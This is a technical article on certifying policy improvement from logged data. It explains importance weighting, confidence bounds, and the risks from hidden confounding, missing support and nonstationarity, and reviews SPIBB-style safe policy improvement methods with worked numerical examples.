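# Hidden confounding, nonstationarity and missing support as threats to certifying policy improvement from logged data

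## What a certificate of improvement claims and assumes

Services that repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as which advertisement to show a visitor or which drug to try first, usually keep logged data, which consists of the recorded context, the action taken and the outcome for each decision. With enough logged data, an analyst can estimate how a different decision rule would do without running it, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. This work draws on causal statistics and reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from experience how to make sequences of decisions. Where a bad rule could harm patients or lose money before anyone noticed, the people responsible for switching to a new rule also want a bound on how badly it could do.

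A policy is a rule, human or automatic, that gives each action a probability in each context. The behavior policy produced the log. The baseline policy is the one now in use, and the candidate policy is the proposed replacement, which must perform at least as well as the baseline. The baseline and behavior policies are often the same, but they differ when the log includes decisions from an earlier version of the system. A policy's value, V, is the expected outcome (or the expected total reward, for a sequence of decisions) if that policy made the decisions.

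A certificate is a statement, computed before deployment, of the form

> Pr( V(candidate) ≥ V(baseline) ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the issuer tolerates, commonly 0.05.

Published guarantees differ in the value that the candidate policy must reach. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user set this floor, and its experiments used an estimate of the initial policy's performance. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) uses the baseline's true value minus a slack ζ. A candidate that is worse than the baseline by up to ζ still passes, so ζ is worth checking before α when judging such a certificate.

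### How to read the probability

The log is the source of the randomness. Another month of the same service would have produced different records, a different bound and perhaps a different candidate policy. The formula limits how often, across such possible logs, the procedure deploys a policy worse than the baseline. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), gives the example of a researcher who computes 0.8 as a 95% lower bound on a new policy's performance. The 95% describes how reliably the method produces correct bounds across possible logs. It would be wrong to tell an executive that the policy will reach 0.8 with probability 0.95, because once the bound has been computed, that claim is either true or false.

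A certification method's error rate applies to all the tests run, so it does not limit the share of false certificates among those issued. Thomas calls a method safe if it seldom returns a bad policy, and returning no policy never counts as an error. He then supposes a performance floor that no policy can reach and constructs a method that returns nothing with probability 1 − α. The method meets the definition, yet every policy it returns is bad. Similarly, if a team tests 100 candidates at α = 0.05 and all are slightly worse than the baseline, it can expect as many as five to pass, and all of those certificates will be false.

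### The standard procedure

The procedure that Thomas and his co-authors published in 2015 is still the plainest way to produce a certificate:

1. Split the log into a small training part and a larger test part. They put one fifth of the records in the training part.
2. Use the training part to choose a single candidate. Any learning algorithm will do, though it helps to search for a policy that looks likely to pass the coming test as well as likely to perform well.
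3. On the test part, reweight the logged outcomes so that their average estimates the candidate's value, and compute a lower bound on that value at confidence 1 − α.
4. If the bound reaches the floor, deploy the candidate. If it does not, report "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

Splitting the data avoids a multiple-comparisons problem. If a search tests two bad policies on the same records, each test can wrongly pass its policy with probability up to α, so the probability of at least one error can reach 2α. A real search covers far more than two policies. Thomas compares skipping the split to forming a hypothesis from a set of data and then testing it on the same data, and his preliminary experiments without a split gave error rates well above the allowed level. If the analyst runs a single test of one candidate on records not used to choose it, the error rate stays at or below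 α, regardless of how the analyst found the candidate.

Splitting the data does not protect a team that repeats the procedure. Over k rounds, the probability of at least one bad deployment can be as high as kα. For twelve monthly certificates at 95% confidence, that bound is 0.6, although the true probability may be lower. The 2015 paper gave the bound as 2α, and *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected it to kα.

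### Importance weighting, and where it needs its assumptions

Step 3 depends on importance weighting. Write X for the recorded context, A for the action and Y for the outcome. Let b(a|x) be the behavior policy's probability of action a in context x, which is the propensity, and let c(a|x) be the candidate's probability of the same action. For a single decision the identity is

> V(candidate) = E[ Y × c(A|X) / b(A|X) ]

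with the expectation taken over the log. An action that the candidate would take more often than the behavior policy did gets a weight above one, and an action it would take less often gets a weight below one. Written out, the right-hand side is the average over contexts of

> Σₐ b(a|X) × [ c(a|X) / b(a|X) ] × E[ Y | X, A = a ] = Σₐ c(a|X) × E[ Y | X, A = a ]

Cancelling b(a|X) requires support, meaning that b(a|X) must be above zero wherever the candidate would take action a. If the behavior policy never took that action in that context, the log has no outcomes to reweight and the action's term drops out of the sum.

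The remaining expression contains E[ Y | X, A = a ], the average outcome among cases with context X that received action a. The candidate's value depends instead on the average outcome if every case with that context received a. The two agree only if there is no hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action and the outcome. Knowing the propensities exactly does not help, since the weights can be right while the outcomes come from an unrepresentative set of cases.

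Finally, the identity averages over contexts and outcomes in the log, while V(candidate) refers to the period after deployment. Equating them assumes that conditions after deployment resemble those when the data were logged.

For a sequence of decisions the weight becomes a product. Let Oₜ be the observation recorded at step t, Aₜ the action, and G the total reward of the sequence:

> V(candidate) = E[ G × ∏ₜ c(Aₜ|Oₜ) / b(Aₜ|Oₜ) ]

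The derivation starts from the probability of a whole logged sequence, which factors into terms for the environment (its starting state, transitions, observations and rewards) and one term per step for the policy. In the ratio of the candidate's probability to the behavior policy's, the environment terms cancel, so the analyst need not know how the environment works. They cancel only if the environment is the same in both cases, which is again the assumption about the future. The policy terms take the simple form above only if each action depended only on the current recorded observation. Thomas calls such policies memoryless and does not mention confounding, but the condition rules out a decision-maker who acted on something the log omits. The support condition must also hold at every step.

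All of this assumes that the propensities are known. When people made the decisions, the propensities may not have been recorded, and *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that importance weighting cannot be applied in that case. Simão and colleagues instead estimate the behavior policy from action frequencies, for a different family of methods that copy the baseline wherever there are few records. The resulting guarantee has a higher error probability and extra slack, which shrinks as the number of logged sequences grows.

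### From weighted outcomes to a lower bound

Weighted outcomes are awkward to average because most are small and a few are very large. In one of Thomas's examples, a simulated agent takes up to 100 steps on a small grid, and the behavior policy picks among four directions at random. About 70% of 500,000 weighted returns were near zero and the largest was about 68, but their mean matched the candidate policy's true value of 0.900 to three decimals. In advance, the analyst could be sure only that no weighted return would exceed about 9 × 10⁵⁹.

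That ceiling matters because the common concentration inequalities depend on the largest possible draw. These inequalities limit how far the average of independent draws can fall from its true mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared four of them on 100,000 simulated runs of Mountain Car, a standard test task, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The mean weighted return was 0.191. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, which is valid but too low to be useful. The paper's own inequality gave 0.154. It caps every weighted return at a threshold, which it sets using a separate twentieth of the data. Capping can only lower the mean, so the lower bound remains valid.

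A t-test needs less data, but it assumes that the average is normally distributed. The bootstrap, which resamples the log many times to see how much the average varies, makes weaker assumptions about the distribution's shape but still offers no strict guarantee. In Mountain Car, the capped inequality without extra safeguards against overfitting needed 900 runs to certify an improvement, while the bootstrap could do so with as few as 50. Simão and colleagues later objected that normality fails when there are few logged sequences and that the bootstrap tends to be too optimistic.

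Other work changed the estimator or loosened the test. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combined the weights with a model's predictions of the outcomes, which reduced the variance and let the procedure accept candidates further from the behavior policy. The benchmark in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) used the 2015 procedure with a t-test at error rates as high as 0.9 and 1, which correspond to 10% and zero confidence. A method called "high confidence" can therefore be run at low confidence, so it is still necessary to check the level used.

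### A running example

A service logged 10,000 decisions between two actions, A and B. The baseline, which is also the behavior policy, chose B with probability 0.2 and A otherwise, regardless of context. B succeeded in 1,200 of 2,000 cases (60%) and A in 4,000 of 8,000 (50%). The candidate policy always chooses B. Suppose the team chose this candidate using an earlier batch, so all 10,000 records can be used for testing.

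The candidate's weights are 1/0.2 = 5 for every B record and 0 for every A record, which gives an estimated value of 5 × 1,200 / 10,000 = 0.60. The baseline's value is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.52. The gain is therefore 0.08, and since the two policies differ only in the 80% of cases where the baseline picks A, it also equals 0.8 times the difference between the success rates:

> estimated gain = 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.08
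>
> standard error = 0.8 × √( 0.60 × 0.40 / 2,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 8,000 ) ≈ 0.0098
>
> one-sided 95% lower bound = 0.08 − 1.645 × 0.0098 ≈ 0.064

The bound is above zero, so the certificate is issued. Bounding the gain directly also accounts for uncertainty in the baseline's value, which comparing the candidate with a fixed floor of 0.52 would not do.

This calculation treats the sample average as normal and holds the counts of 2,000 and 8,000 fixed. Both are mild assumptions at this sample size. The alternative is to give each record its own weighted gain, (weight − 1) × outcome, which is 4 for a success with B, −1 for a success with A and 0 for any failure. These gains also average 0.08, and standard inequalities apply to them.

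| Method | 95% lower bound on the gain |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, counts held fixed | 0.064 |
| Normal approximation on the weighted gains | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality (uses range and sample variance) | 0.034 |
| Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality (uses range only) | 0.019 |

All four support deployment. With a single decision and a smallest propensity of 0.2, the weights never exceed 5, so even the crudest inequality works tolerably well. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses an empirical Bernstein bound for such single decisions and warns of high variance when propensities are small.

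### Sampling error and identification error

Every bound in the table deals with sampling error, the gap between an estimate from this log and what an unlimited log from the same source would give. This error shrinks as records accumulate, and *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) puts the allowance for it in a separate term of the guarantee that typically goes to zero. With a million decisions in the same proportions, the lower bound on the gain would rise from 0.064 to about 0.078.

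A policy's value is identified if unlimited logged data would determine it under the stated assumptions. If an assumption is false, the estimate can converge to the wrong value, and identification error is the gap between that value and the one the policy will actually have. More data of the same kind does not reduce this error. The confidence level 1 − α does not account for it because the derivation of α assumes that the assumptions hold.

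In the running example, a hidden confounder could make the certificate false. Suppose that 5,500 of the 10,000 cases were easy and 4,500 hard, that easy cases succeed 70% of the time and hard ones 30%, and that the choice between A and B makes no difference. The log does not record difficulty, but the staff could see it, and they chose B in 1,500 of the easy cases and 500 of the hard ones. B's successes then number 1,050 + 150 = 1,200, and A's number 2,800 + 1,200 = 4,000. These counts match the original log, so the certified gain is still at least 0.064, although the true gain is zero. With a million records, the team would be more confident in the same false conclusion. Analysts can study how strong a hidden factor must be to cause this error by using the sensitivity parameter Γ, an assumed limit on how far hidden confounders could change the odds of an action.

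The effect of missing support depends on the estimator. Thomas proves that when outcomes cannot be negative, missing support can only make the plain importance-weighted average too low in expectation, so a valid lower bound built on it remains valid. Many analysts prefer the self-normalized version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this version as biased but often much less variable, and as converging to the correct value. Without support, that convergence fails. Suppose a candidate picks each of two actions half the time, the first always fails and the second always succeeds, and the log contains only the second. The candidate's value is 0.5, but the self-normalized estimate is 1 at every sample size. Propensity diagnostics are meant to detect such cases before anyone computes a bound.

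Very rare actions make the two kinds of error hard to distinguish. In another of Thomas's grid examples, one sequence of moves had probability about 0.5 under the candidate and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under the behavior policy, and it accounted for more than half of the candidate's expected return. Support held and the error was formally sampling error, but after 4 million logged sequences the estimates were little closer to the true value.

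Thomas illustrates change over time with bacteria that become resistant to a drug after the hospital has collected its data, so the old records overstate the drug's effectiveness. In the running example, the gain would disappear if B's success rate fell to 50% after deployment while A's stayed the same. Thomas and colleagues concede that their guarantees are only approximate in a changing environment, and suggest that the t-test's false assumption of normality may be a minor problem by comparison. One response is to forecast the candidate policy's future value, but this requires its own assumptions.

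The low error rates in the 2015 experiments are evidence only about sampling error. Thomas and colleagues allowed a 5% rate of false certificates, and found none in the grid and digital marketing tasks and fewer than 0.6% in Mountain Car. All three tasks were simulations with fixed dynamics, though the marketing one was fitted to a company's data, and the researchers knew exactly how the behavior policies chose actions. Hidden confounding and drift therefore could not arise.

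Hidden confounding also doesn't affect the estimate of the baseline's value. In the running example, the baseline is the policy that made the logged decisions, including any unrecorded knowledge the staff used, so its value is the log's average outcome, 5,200 successes in 10,000 decisions. This 0.52 requires no reweighting and is as correct in the version with easy and hard cases as in the original. Only the 0.60 for "always B" is in doubt, because 8,000 cases never received B and their outcomes under B must be inferred from the cases that did.

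## Checking which actions the log contains

We can infer how the A cases would have done under B only if the log contains B decisions in every kind of context. Deployed systems are often designed in ways that break this condition. Typical reasons are that clinical guidelines rule out a treatment for certain patients and that advertising systems never show some ads outside set criteria (Tamano, 2025, *DOLCE*).

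Suppose the service in the running example had such a rule. In 25% of contexts the baseline always chose A, and in the rest it chose B with probability 0.2 as before.

| Contexts | B decisions | B successes | A decisions | A successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B sometimes chosen (7,500) | 1,500 | 900 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| B never chosen (2,500) | 0 | none | 2,500 | 1,250 |

The baseline's value is now 5,150 / 10,000 = 0.515. The candidate's weights are still 5 for B records and 0 for A records. The importance-weighted estimate depends on how the team scores the outcomes:

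> success 1, failure 0: 5 × 900 / 10,000 = 0.45, against 0.515 for the baseline
>
> success 0, failure −1: 5 × (−600) / 10,000 = −0.30, against −0.485 for the baseline

The candidate looks worse by 0.065 under the first scoring and better by 0.185 under the second. Subtracting 1 from every outcome should not change which policy is better, and it would not have done so with the original log. Under the second scoring, the normal approximation on the weighted gains gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.166, compared with 0.055 on the original log, so the gap in the data makes the certificate look stronger.

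The error comes from the 2,500 contexts where the candidate would choose B and the log has no B records. They add nothing to the sum, but the formula still divides by 10,000, so it effectively scores each of those unseen decisions as zero. Zero is the worst possible outcome under the first scoring and the best possible under the second. If B's success rate in those contexts is q, the true gain is −0.065 + 0.25q, which ranges from −0.065 to 0.185. Under the second scoring, the candidate's true value could be as low as −0.55. "Always B" is an improvement only if q exceeds 0.26, and the log contains no evidence about q.

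Zero represents a different outcome on other scales. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) scored survival of sepsis as +100 and death as −100, so an implicit zero corresponds to a 50% death rate, while the patients' actual rate was 21%. Self-normalized weighting removes the dependence on scoring by dividing by the sum of the weights, which gives a gain of 0.085 on either scale, but this assumes that B would succeed 60% of the time in the contexts where nobody tried it.

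### The bias result and support divergence

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, worked out the general case for single decisions. Let U(x) be the set of actions with propensity zero in context x, and let r(x, a) be the average outcome of action a in that context. Then

> bias of importance weighting = − E[ Σ_{a in U(X)} c(a|X) × r(X, a) ]

The bias is the negative of the expected reward the candidate would collect from unsupported actions, because those actions are missing from the weighted sum. In the example, the bias is −0.25q under the first scoring and 0.25(1 − q) under the second.

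They also define the support divergence of a candidate from the behavior policy:

> D = E[ Σ_{a in U(X)} c(a|X) ]

Let D be the share of the candidate policy's decisions that fall on actions with propensity zero, which is 0.25 in the example. The candidate's true value could lie anywhere in a range whose width is D times the difference between the highest and lowest possible outcomes, however large the log is.

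Missing support can do further damage when an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that for any set of policies that includes the behavior policy, there is a pattern of rewards between r_min and r_max under which the search can return a policy that falls short of the best one in the set by at least

> (r_max − r_min) × (largest D in the set)

even with infinite data. To prove this, they let every supported action earn r_min and every unsupported action earn r_max. A policy's estimate is then r_min times the share of its decisions on supported actions. If r_min is not negative, no estimate can exceed r_min, so the search can settle on the behavior policy, which earns only r_min. The policy with the largest D would have earned r_max on its unsupported share. When rewards are never positive, exchanging the best and worst outcomes produces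 a loss of the same size, but now the search picks the policy with the unsupported actions. Their illustration is of this second kind: with rewards between −1 and 0, a policy worth −0.7 with D = 0.6 can look as good as one worth −0.1.

This is a worst case, and the harm from an actual log may be much smaller. But a single policy with a large D is enough to create the risk, and searches find such policies. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned sepsis policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had been treated aggressively, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no data on minimal treatment for these patients, so it rated that option more highly.

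### Why clipping does not help

Clipping caps large weights, and variance penalties make a search less likely to choose policies that depend on them. An unsupported action has no records, so it has no weights to cap. In the example, every weight is 0 or 5, and a million records would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure of 0.185.

Sachdeva and colleagues ran experiments that separated the effect of missing support from that of high variance. They set every propensity below 0.01 to zero, which removed actions from the log and kept the remaining weights small enough that variance was not a concern. One task was to choose labels for images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the other used credit-card records. On both, policies learned by plain importance weighting got worse as more actions lost support, and shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 made learning much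 worse still.

Later work has kept the bias result and looked for extra information about the unsupported actions. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, conclude that logged data alone cannot remove the bias when the unsupported set is large, unless the analyst can learn a reward model for every action. Doubly robust estimates replace the implicit zero reward for unsupported actions with a model's prediction. Their bias then depends on the model's error on those actions, as Tamano notes, and the analyst cannot check that error because the log has no outcomes for them.

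### Measuring the gap

Missing support usually doesn't cause a division-by-zero error, because software computes c(a|x) / b(a|x) only for logged actions, all of which had positive propensity. The analyst has to look up the propensity of each action that the candidate would take. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses weights this way to check overlap, since a weight is undefined wherever current practice gives the action probability zero. The candidate's probability on zero-propensity actions, averaged over all logged contexts, estimates D directly.

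This requires the behavior policy's probability for every action, while many logs record it only for the action taken. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the recorded ones are enough, because

> E[ average weight ] + D = 1

In the example, the average weight is 5 × 1,500 / 10,000 = 0.75, so the estimated D is 0.25. The standard error is about 0.018, so chance does not explain this estimate, but a D of 0.02 would be too small to detect in a log of this size. The check only works with raw weights, because self-normalized weights always average 1 and clipping lowers the average even when support is complete.

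An average importance weight well above 1 cannot come from missing support and suggests that the propensities are wrong. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) describes a related check that medical statisticians use on estimated propensities. If the propensity model is right, a rescaled version of the weights should average 1.

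Propensities recorded at the time of each decision are the most reliable, and the analyst can test them against the data. Among records where B's recorded propensity was about 0.2, about a fifth should be B decisions. Estimated propensities can hide missing support. Logistic regression never returns exactly zero, so it might give B a propensity of 2% in the 2,500 contexts where the rule excluded it. An analyst who looked up the propensities directly would then find full support, although the weighted estimate would still contain nothing from those contexts.

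### Effective sample size

Support can also be present but thin, so that a few records with very large weights decide the estimate. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

> ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

On the original log, "always B" has 2,000 records of weight 5:

> ESS = (2,000 × 5)² / (2,000 × 5²) = 100,000,000 / 50,000 = 2,000

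Adding one B record from a context where B's propensity was 0.001 would add a weight of 1,000 and cut the ESS to about 115. But when B is missing from a quarter of contexts, the ESS is 1,500, which looks adequate. The ESS measures how evenly the weights are spread over existing records, so it can't be used to detect decisions with no records. The analyst also needs the average weight for that.

Published ESS values are often very low. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated a learned policy for stroke medication on 44,894 patients. The ESS was 0.21%, or about 94 patients, so Rhee ruled out importance weighting. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an ESS of 1.0 out of 500 for one learned policy. When the weights were scaled to average 1, the largest was 499.9, so the estimate was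 in effect one patient's outcome. This happened despite a cap on the ratio at each step, which affected almost 18% of the ratios.

The ESS also shows how far a candidate can move from logged behavior before the log has too little relevant data to evaluate it. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) considers systems in which a language model writes N answers and returns the one a scoring model ranks highest. On 3,973 mathematics prompts, the ESS fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. At N = 512 it was about 10, and only 0.5% of prompts had any weight.

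### Zero counts and zero propensity

A log may contain no examples of an action that the logging policy takes with positive probability. If the analyst divides the original 10,000 records into 1,000 groups of ten similar contexts, each group has a 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% chance of containing no B decision, although B's propensity is 0.2 throughout. Estimating propensities from the frequencies in each group would then give a D of about 0.11 when the true value is zero. More records would correct this mistake, but they would not help where a rule forbids B, because B's propensity there is zero.

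A large group with no B decisions is stronger evidence, but it still can't establish a propensity of zero. Seeing no B decisions in 2,500 contexts rules out, at 95% confidence, only propensities above about 0.12%. If the propensity there were 0.01%, about 78% of such logs would contain no B decision from these contexts. In the others, each B record would have a weight of 10,000, and a single success would add 1 to the estimate of a value that can't exceed 1. Support would hold formally, but the average weight would usually be 0.75, as under an outright ban. The practical difference is small for a certificate based on this one log.

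The analyst can settle the question by looking at how the decisions were made. In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) assume that the analyst can run the logging policy's code on any context and compute each action's exact probability, including true zeros. They applied their method to an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers received coupons. With human decision-makers there is no code to run, so the analyst has to ask about guidelines and eligibility rules. The reason an action is missing also matters. Sachdeva and colleagues expect system designers to exclude actions they believe to be poor. If so, an action's outcomes in the contexts where it was allowed would overstate how well it would do in the contexts where it was excluded.

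### Many recorded covariates

Recording more about each case makes a hidden confounder less likely, but it also makes the action easier to predict. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this tension. Suppose B's odds start at 1 to 4, a propensity of 0.2, and each of ten recorded covariates either multiplies or divides those odds by 1.5. If all ten divide the odds, B's propensity is about 0.4% and a B record has a weight of about 230. With twenty such covariates, the weight would be about 13,300.

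D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, distinguish population overlap, where every propensity is above zero, from strict overlap, where every propensity is at least some fixed η. Many standard error guarantees need the strict version. For two equally common actions, they show that strict overlap limits how far the covariates as a whole can differ between the cases that received each action. The limit, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are), is

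> (1 − 2η) × ln( (1 − η) / η )

which is about 1.76 for η = 0.1. It does not grow with the number of covariates. With 100 of them, each can add less than 0.018 on average to what the others already reveal about the action. Their results concern the whole population, so a larger sample does not relax the limit.

They also prove that under strict overlap no classifier can predict the action from the context with accuracy above 1 − η, which gives a quick test. Guessing A every time is right for 80% of the original log, which is consistent with η = 0.2. It is right for 85% of the altered log, so some propensity there is below 0.2. A propensity of 0.15 in every context would produce the same accuracy, so the test can rule out a claimed η without showing where support is missing.

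### Long sequences of decisions

If the service in the original example made five decisions per customer, the baseline would choose B all five times with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. A log of 10,000 customers would contain about three such sequences, each with weight 3,125. With ten decisions per customer, the expected number of all-B sequences would be about 0.001.

In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, doctors chose among 25 dose combinations every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167. Patients who matched the learned policy also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals against 13 for patients in general. With one of the estimators, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy, because the untreated patients were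 less ill to begin with.

Spear and colleagues studied the same treatment problem in 2026, with up to 18 steps per patient. They tested whether reweighting made patients who had received different treatment sequences comparable in their recorded characteristics. By the fourth step the variances in that comparison had diverged, and limiting the choice to five fluid doses delayed this by only one step. They concluded that either existing studies of this kind have a high risk of bias or the available balance checks are inadequate for sequences this long.

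## Certifying improvement when actions are rare or missing

A team whose candidate policy relies on actions missing from the log has three options. It can keep the baseline's behavior where the log has few records, search for a new policy while penalizing uncertainty, or keep the candidate and make an assumption about the unobserved outcomes.

In the altered log of the running example, a rule barred B in 25% of contexts, and "always B" beats the baseline's 0.515 only if q, B's unknown success rate there, exceeds 0.26. Now take a restricted candidate that chooses B where the baseline sometimes did, and A everywhere else:

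> value = 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.575
>
> gain over the baseline = 0.575 − 0.515 = 0.06
>
> one-sided 95% lower bound ≈ 0.06 − 1.645 × 0.0085 ≈ 0.046

This calculation uses no unseen outcomes. The team can also run it on the same records they used to choose the restriction, because they made that choice from the contexts and actions without looking at the outcomes.

"Always B" beats the restricted candidate only if q exceeds 0.50, which is A's success rate in the contexts concerned. If q is between 0.26 and 0.50, "always B" improves on the baseline but is still worse than the restricted candidate. Extrapolating is therefore worthwhile only when there is some reason to expect B to beat A in the contexts where nobody tried B. The team can lose at most 0.125 by keeping A there, in the case where B would always have succeeded.

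### Copying the baseline where records are few

For sequences of decisions, the standard way to restrict a candidate is SPIBB, the method of *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, whose conference version appeared in 2019. It works with a finite list of states, meaning the situations in which a decision can arise. The analyst sets a count threshold m and proceeds as follows:

1. Count how often the log contains each action in each state.
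2. Where an action has fewer than m records in a state, give it exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
3. Give all the remaining probability in that state to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value.
4. Re-estimate the values under the new policy, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the baseline picks three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the third has fewer records than the threshold. The new policy keeps the third action at 0.1 and gives the remaining 0.9 to the better of the other two. In the altered example, B has no records in the barred contexts, so SPIBB keeps A there. It switches to B elsewhere if the threshold is below 1,500, which gives the restricted candidate above.

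The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − α, the new policy's value is at least the baseline's minus a slack ζ:

> ζ = [ 4 × Vmax / (1 − γ) ] × √( (2/m) × ln( 2 × S × K × 2^S / α ) ) − estimated gain

S is the number of states and K the number of actions. Vmax is the largest absolute value of a sequence's total reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in a model fitted to the log. The product S × K appears because the bound must hold for every state and action at once, and 2^S appears because it must also cover every possible error in predicting the next state.

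An earlier theorem gave a similar guarantee only if every action had enough records in every state, which almost never happens. Here the analyst chooses m, and the rarely recorded actions do not enter the bound because both policies assign them the same probabilities.

The count that the theorem requires is nevertheless very large. Take ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, total rewards between −1 and 1, α = 0.05 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, and leave out the estimated gain:

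> ln( 2 × 10 × 2 × 2¹⁰ / 0.05 ) ≈ 13.6
>
> m = 32 × 13.6 / (0.1² × 0.1²) ≈ 4.4 million

The policy may change an action's probability in a state only if the data contain at least 4.4 million records of that action there. Allowing changes to all 20 state-action combinations would take at least 87 million records, and would still guarantee only that the policy loses no more than 0.1.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) did the same calculation in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* for Wet Chicken, a simulation in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall without going over. It has 25 positions and five actions. The baseline scored 29.5 and the best possible policy 43.1. For a tolerated loss of 8 at α = 0.05, the formula gives about 2.1 million records for each combination of position and action. The paper's figure of 1,832,114 corresponds to α =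 0.95. They left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because it would only have returned the baseline.

In the performance experiments on the same task, the best threshold was m = 7. With that value, the theorem's slack is about 4,300, on a task where no policy scores above 43.1. The theorem therefore offers no assurance for SPIBB with the settings people use in practice, and support for those settings has to come from experiments.

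The SPIBB experiments began in 2019 with a 5 × 5 grid on which the baseline policy had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 logs and averaged the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but did very badly in the worst runs, sometimes even with large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log contained them only once or twice, and ordinary learning relied on those few outcomes. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline except at low thresholds on logs of ten sequences. A relaxed variant can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. It has no guarantee, but it usually did better than the strict version, probably because the baseline avoided those actions when they were poor. When the logs came from a policy that chose at random, the strict version did slightly better.

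Even in a single-decision problem, SPIBB's theorem is much weaker than a direct test. In the original running example, with outcomes centred on zero so that Vmax is 0.5, setting m = 2,000 gives a slack of about 0.06 after subtracting the estimated gain of 0.08, so the theorem would certify only that "always B" loses no more than 0.06. The crudest inequality in the earlier table certified a gain of at least 0.019 from the same records. It is usually better to use SPIBB to choose a candidate in step 2 of the standard procedure, and to get the certificate by testing that candidate on held-out records. This test is still difficult for long sequences, because the importance weights multiply from step to step.

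### A softer limit, and the error in its proof

A threshold treats an action with m − 1 records as unusable and one with m records as fully known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with an error budget ε for each state:

> Σₐ e(x, a) × | new(a|x) − b(a|x) | ≤ ε

Here e(x, a) bounds the error in what the log shows about action a in state x. One version is √( (2/N) × ln( 2 × S × K / α ) ), where N is the number of records of that action in that state. Moving probability between well-recorded actions uses little of the budget. If an action has no records, its error bound is infinite, so its probability cannot change.

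In the original example, treated as one state, the error is about 0.066 for B and 0.033 for A. Shifting probability from A to B uses the sum of these errors, about 0.099, per unit shifted. A budget of 0.05 therefore allows a shift of 0.50, which would raise B's probability from 0.2 to 0.7. With 20 B records and 80 A records, the same budget would allow a shift of only 0.05.

Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety theorems. The first applies only if the new policy also looks at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the baseline's estimated action values. Their algorithms meet this condition when stopped after one round of improvement. The second was meant to cover the full algorithms and assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast along a sequence. On average, the error bound at the next step must be less than 1/γ times the current bound.

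Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in very simple cases. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the log contains N visits to the first state, those visits are divided among the n final states, so the average error at the final states is at least √n times the error at the first. The assumption fails once √n exceeds 1/γ, so two final states are enough for any γ above about 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also checked the randomly generated problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and log for which the assumption held. By then, Simão and colleagues had repeated the safety claim.

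The corrected method adds the missing condition to the search, requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, based on the returns observed in the log. With probability 1 − α, the new policy then loses no more than ε × Gmax / (1 − γ), where Gmax is the largest possible return in absolute value. In the example above, this bound is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The proof requires the returns for each state and action to be independent. In one long log, returns that start a few steps apart share most of their rewards, so an analyst would have to select records that avoid this overlap.

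The corrected method performed almost as well as the original soft version across 10,000 simulated runs per setting, and both beat strict SPIBB. Another variant without a guarantee, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, performed best in the family.

### When the baseline itself has to be estimated

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities. When Simão and colleagues replace them with the action frequencies in the log, the guarantee's error rate rises to α + 2α′ and the slack grows by

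> [ 2 × Rmax / (1 − γ) ] × √( ( 3 × S × K + 4 × ln(1/α′) ) / (2n) )

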